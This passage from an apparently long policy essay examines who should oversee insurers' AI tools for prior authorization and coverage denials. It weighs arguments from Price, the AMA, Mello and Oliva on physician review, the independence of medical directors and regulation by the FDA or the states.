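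An investigation needs both data scientists and physicians, because a data scientist can find that denials have tripled at one hospital but needs a physician to judge whether they were wrong. Nobody should be able to veto an investigation, since the people most likely to want to stop one are those whose budgets benefit from the denials.

The most debatable entry lets one physician suspend a model without anyone else's agreement. She might be mistaken, but the suspension would add a modest amount of work if she stops only the recommended denials. At an insurer that denies 200 requests a week, ten more minutes on each would take about 33 hours, or roughly one extra doctor. If 15% of those denials are wrong, waiting four weeks for a committee would allow about 120 wrongful denials, although physicians working without the model would make some of the same mistakes. Restarting the model is less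 urgent, so it can also require the data scientist's agreement.

### Price's case against relying on clinicians

Under this division, the physician who reviews a single case is not responsible for the quality of the model. Price (2025) makes the fullest argument for that choice in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, though he writes about doctors who use AI to treat patients, not about insurers. He observes that the FDA or a national body can do some of the work of governing medical AI and the hospital can do some more, but that a large amount is left to the treating doctor, who is poorly prepared for it.

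Price argues that many doctors know little about how AI works or where its biases come from, tend to defer to a machine that is usually right, and don't have time to check it. Medical schools are adding AI to their courses, which should help with the first problem but not the other two. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price added that the right expert is often not there. For example, a clinic without an ophthalmologist gains little from a tool that does an ophthalmologist's job if an ophthalmologist has to confirm every answer.

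In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) describes an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst in a patient's thyroid that the AI flags as probably cancer. Accepting the AI's answer could lead to unnecessary treatment. To reject it, the doctor has to document her reasons, and she may be liable if the AI turns out to be right. Toro-Tobon argues that this arrangement moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

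In the short term, Price wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians narrow, clearly defined roles, supported by training and continuing monitoring. He told Michigan Law that explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from checking whether it is accurate. In the longer term, he wants some AI systems that work safely with little or no clinician oversight. The FDA would have developers test them under those conditions, and experts would audit random samples once the systems were in use.

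The short-term remedy suits insurers well. A reviewer whose only job is to find out what is unusual about the hip patient will probably do it better than one who must also guard against bias in the model. The long-term plan already fits automatic approval, if somebody audits the approvals.

The plan is much less attractive for denials, because the main benefit of unsupervised medical AI is that people without a specialist nearby can get care, and a denial doesn't provide any. Still, Price's reasoning raises the uncomfortable question of whether it would be right to keep physicians in the process if audits showed that software alone made fewer wrongful denials than they did.

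How to divide the work depends on why a physician is involved. Price (2024), in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4*, points out that people want different things from a human in the loop. System designers may want accuracy, while a patient may want someone to put her interests first, or may think it undignified for a machine to decide. Doctors may want to stay in control because their job security and prestige depend on it. If accuracy is all that matters, better software should replace the physician, but no software should if a patient is entitled to have someone listen to her case and answer for the result.

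### The AMA's case for physician leadership

The AMA takes the second view. Its chief executive, John Whyte, has argued that medicine is more than a collection of tasks and needs human judgment and intuition, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. The article adds that malpractice law generally assumes a physician remains responsible for exercising independent judgment, so it would be unclear who was liable if a health system removed the physician.

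The American Medical Association's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026) records how its delegates applied this view to insurers. The AMA's board had proposed that "qualified, specialty-appropriate clinicians" with no incentive to deny care should review AI-informed denials. The delegates required physicians instead and added the specialty and licensing conditions from the AMA's model state bill. They also called for technical standards that would show whether a human had reviewed a decision and what the reviewer's specialty was.

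The AMA's position is clearer on who should decide a denial than on who should look after the model. The same policy supports state rules that promote "clinician oversight" and "audit authority", but it doesn't specify who would audit what. A same-specialty physician could help interpret the pain scores, but her specialty wouldn't help her find the leaked therapy schedule.

Price and the AMA therefore disagree less than they seem to. An insurer could allow only physicians to deny care, as the AMA wants, without treating their signatures as a safety check on the software. The two positions would conflict if insurers or legislators used physicians' involvement as a reason to skip testing the software.

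### A thousand uses of AI

Most of the people who use these tools every day are not physicians. When Mello and colleagues assessed AI tools at Stanford Health Care, they found that some of the administrative staff who prepare insurance requests had a very limited understanding of how generative AI works and where it fails. They suspect the same is true of insurers' claims staff, who often have no clinical training and work under extreme time pressure. They are extrapolating from one hospital system, and nobody seems to have tested insurers' staff.

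The inference is plausible, and it matters because these staff handle a file before the physician does. Someone who doesn't know that a language model can leave out a fact has no reason to compare its summary with the original notes. Mello and colleagues recommend basic training in the tools' common errors. But the physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour course and still did worse when the AI was wrong, so an insurer shouldn't expect a short course to fix the problem.

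The number of tools is also a problem. Mello and colleagues give a figure of 1,000 at one large insurer, citing a Wall Street Journal article about UnitedHealth. The figure in the article's headline is for "use cases", and one tool may have several, so there may be fewer than 1,000 tools. A medical director who spent a whole working year only on reviewing 1,000 tools would have less than two hours for each.

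If only 50 of them bear on medical necessity, she has about 36 hours for each, which is enough for useful work. The first job is therefore to list every use that could contribute to a denial, including summaries and draft letters. Mello and colleagues similarly want the closest scrutiny for tools that could wrongly indicate that a request should be denied. They also note that the federal standards for AI in Medicare Advantage do not require insurers to have any process for ensuring that they comply.

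### Whether a medical director can be independent

In the table, the medical director has the power to set a threshold and to reject or suspend a model. These powers have little value unless she can use them against her employer's wishes.

She normally works for the insurer, so the managers who lose money when she suspends a model may also decide whether she keeps her job, which puts pressure on her even if they never threaten her. Suppose she gets a $50,000 bonus if the plan meets its savings target, and in November she finds that a model is wrongly denying care to people who live alone. If the plan will miss its target without the model, she loses the bonus by suspending it. Quotas put similar pressure on the reviewers under her, and the companies in WISeR face it as a whole because they earn a share of the savings. If she were paid a fixed salary, she would have no bonus to lose, but she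 would still depend on the insurer for her job.

She also needs to know the vendors' labels and error rates. If the vendors keep these secret, she can act only on suspicion. Sometimes another company reviews the requests, as naviHealth does for several insurers, and she may then have to answer for physicians she didn't hire and can't dismiss.

She could lose her medical licence, which gives her a reason to resist pressure. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an Arizona appeals court held that the state medical board had authority over an insurer's medical director who had refused to authorise a gallbladder operation. But that case was about one patient, and it is much less clear that a board could discipline a director for approving a bad threshold. A state could resolve this by making her legally responsible for the models as well as for individual denials.

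The AMA's delegates adopted another policy in 2026 that might help, although they mainly had medical practices in mind. It supports a federal law to stop insurers, private equity firms and other lay owners from controlling a physician's "independent professional judgment or clinical decisions", and it backs protection for whistleblowers. The text in the AMA report doesn't exclude physicians who work for insurers. If an insurer overruled its medical director's decision to suspend software, she could try to use such a law, but the insurer would reply that the decision was not clinical.

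Insurance has a better precedent in the appointed actuary, who gives a formal opinion each year on whether the company has set aside enough money to pay its claims. The company's board appoints the actuary, and if it replaces them, the company must notify the state regulator and report any recent disagreements. Hospital laboratories have a similar role. One person Owens and colleagues interviewed pointed out that federal rules require each laboratory to name a director, who can delegate the work but must have certain skills and document the testing.

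Under terms like these, a medical director could probably suspend a model without losing her job soon after. She would still be a poor choice to decide alone whether a model should recommend denials at all, because her employer will usually have already paid for it.

### Why hospital oversight may not transfer

Hospitals partly address the problem of a physician facing her employer alone by organising their physicians into a medical staff. The medical staff has its own bylaws and usually elects its leaders, reviews its members' work, and answers to the hospital's governing board for the quality of care. In 2026 the AMA's delegates voted on whether the medical staff should also oversee the hospital's AI.

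The resolution originally recommended that medical staffs include "physician reviews of all augmented intelligence tools and applications". According to the American Medical Association report, some people who testified warned that this wording, read literally, might be impractical because it would require reviewing every tool. The delegates removed "all" and changed "reviews" to "oversight", so the adopted text recommends "physician oversight of augmented intelligence tools and applications", including recommendations that affect patient care.

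The original wording demanded too much, but it specified an activity. A hospital could satisfy the new wording with a committee that meets twice a year. In 2024, by contrast, California's legislature replaced "supervises" with a specific duty.

Even a good version of the hospital rule would be hard to apply to an insurer. The resolution covers hospitals "and other healthcare facilities", and an insurer's review department is not clearly either one. Insurers' physicians have no comparable self-governing staff. A hospital also depends on its doctors to bring in and treat patients, so it has to take their collective objections seriously, whereas an insurer can contract with another review company. That difference is smaller than it used to be, because many hospital doctors are now employees too. Hospital doctors may also see that a tool has failed when their patients get worse.

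Medicare Advantage insurers already have a slightly similar committee. Under the rule CMS issued in April 2023, an insurer that uses prior authorization must have a utilization management committee led by a medical director. Most of its members must be practising physicians, and at least one of those must be independent of the insurer. The committee reviews the insurer's prior authorization policies every year. CMS could require it to review the models as well, but would also have to require more independent members, since the others can easily outvote one.

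### What insurers have promised

Insurers generally say they are handling most of this. They told California's legislators that health professionals already monitored their tools, and UnitedHealth and Cigna both deny that software makes their medical decisions.

In June 2025, dozens of insurers pledged through their trade associations, AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, to require prior authorization for fewer services, honour existing approvals for a time when a patient changes plans, and explain their decisions more clearly. By 2027, they aim to give at least 80% of electronic approvals in real time when the paperwork is complete. They also affirmed that medical professionals would continue to review every request that insurers turn down for clinical reasons.

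Patients would benefit from most of this. Mello and colleagues call clearer explanations a step in the right direction, and fewer reviews would mean fewer chances for a model to be wrong. But the promise about medical professionals only continues what insurers say they already do. It doesn't specify physicians or how long reviewers should spend on a file. None of the commitments covers testing a model or measuring its wrongful denials. Real-time approval on that scale also requires software to approve many requests by itself, so it matters more who sets the threshold for approval.

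The pledge is voluntary, and an insurer that breaks it mainly risks embarrassment.

### Oliva's proposal for review before use

Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, wants an outside regulator to examine coverage algorithms before insurers use them. She starts from a contrast that the CMA's witness also drew in California. The FDA often reviews diagnostic software, but usually nobody reviews insurers' software. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* summarises her argument that insurers' software can also injure people. In a 2024 survey she cites, 82% of physicians said that delays can lead patients to abandon treatment.

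*Algorithms Deny Humans Health Care* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, after the company began automating its reviews. The timing suggests that the software contributed to the rise, but it doesn't prove this or show that the extra denials were wrong.

Oliva would have the FDA review these algorithms for safety before use and monitor them afterwards, as it does with some medical software. A regulator could inspect a vendor's trade secrets without publishing them, which would solve a problem the medical director can't solve alone. It could also compare the same product across several insurers. Oliva's definition covers any software that insurers rely on to judge medical necessity, so it seems to include a fixed list like Cigna's PxDx.

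The FDA's legal authority to regulate coverage software is doubtful. Federal law defines a medical device as, among other things, an article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease" or in its cure, treatment or prevention. Insurers would say that they intend their software to decide what they pay for, not how anyone is treated. Oliva argues that the FDA could interpret "intended use" to include software that controls access to treatment. If that failed, Congress could add coverage software to the definition.

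In 2016 Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device to exclude some software, including programs for the administrative support of a health care facility. Its examples include processing claims and determining eligibility for health benefits. Oliva could reply that an insurer is not a health care facility, and that judging medical necessity is different from checking whether someone has coverage.

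Another exclusion covers software that only informs a health professional and lets her check the reasons for its advice. Price explains that this exclusion assumes she has the time and training to evaluate the advice. An insurer could use it to argue that having a physician review the model's advice made outside review unnecessary, even if she never disagreed with the model. The FDA's 2022 guidance would have made that argument harder for a tool that gave only one recommendation, such as "deny", but the agency revised the guidance in 2026.

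Oliva, in *How artificial intelligence controls your health insurance coverage*, accepts that the FDA's current powers may not be enough, and suggests that CMS and the states could require independent testing in the meantime. She thinks a patchwork of state rules might persuade insurers to support a single national standard. Her article also repeats the persistent error that California's 2024 statute requires a licensed physician to supervise the use of coverage algorithms. The legislature deleted the sentence that would have required this. Her broader complaint, that state laws do not make neutral experts review the algorithms before use, is still correct for California.

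### Whether the FDA would do it well

Even if the FDA has the authority, its record with medical AI is a reason for caution. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, argues that the agency's initial review is not very searching and its later monitoring is minimal. The FDA had authorised more than 1,350 AI devices by January 2026. Yet a study of the 903 authorised by August 2024 found that performance was reported by sex for fewer than a third and by age for under a quarter.

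After a device is on sale, the FDA relies mainly on reports of injuries and malfunctions. Manufacturers submit almost 97% of all device reports, and nearly a third arrive late. For AI devices, 98% of the reports between 2010 and 2023 were about just five products. This system would work even worse for coverage software. If the hip patient went home too early and fell on the stairs, the hospital that treated her would report a broken wrist, if it reported anything, and would not know that an algorithm had contributed.

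A model can also change after its review. A developer can get an updated device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to the previous version. Several small changes can add up to a very different product, which Price calls "predicate creep". The FDA now lets developers submit a plan for future changes with the original application, and changes within the plan need no new review. A similar plan might work for routine updates to coverage criteria. But a review before sale cannot show which threshold an insurer will choose, or whether its nurses will treat a prediction as a limit.

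Some people think the FDA already does too much. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants it to relax enforcement for some medical software in exchange for more transparency from developers. Insurers and vendors might also complain that review before use would stifle innovation. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026), a review of Oliva's later work, reports Oliva's reply that a rule has succeeded if it makes an unsound algorithm unprofitable to sell. That is a good answer for unsound algorithms, but it doesn't address the delay to sound ones or the advantage that a costly review gives large vendors.

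### A state regulator for algorithms

In this later article, due to appear in 2027, Oliva turns from the FDA to the states. Her model Algorithm Validation Act would require vendors to validate a coverage algorithm before any insurer uses it and to keep monitoring it afterwards. Vendors would also have to disclose enough information for patients to appeal, and patients could sue. New state Algorithm Policy Offices would enforce the law, because Oliva thinks insurance commissioners are poorly suited to evaluating complex AI.

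The proposal places the duties on vendors rather than health plans, in the hope of avoiding ERISA preemption. States can already regulate products that employers' plans buy, and Oliva argues that coverage software is such a product. Monahan calls this "extremely clever". Both accept that courts might disagree, because a law written specifically about coverage decisions looks less like a general product rule than, say, a sales tax does. The summary of the proposal also doesn't explain what would happen when an insurer builds its own model and has no vendor.

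According to Monahan, even an adverse ERISA ruling would put only self-insured employers' plans beyond the reach of a state law. That is probably too optimistic about Medicare Advantage, where federal standards displace most state regulation regardless of ERISA. Congress could also override such a law, as it could other state rules on AI.

The staffing of these offices raises the same question as that of the insurer's own committee. Monahan lists data scientists, biostatisticians, health services researchers and civil rights lawyers, but no practising physicians or specialists in insurance contracts. An office with that staff would have a good chance of finding the leaked therapy schedule, but it could easily approve a model that treats a confused patient's silence as recovery, or one that requires more improvement than the policy does.
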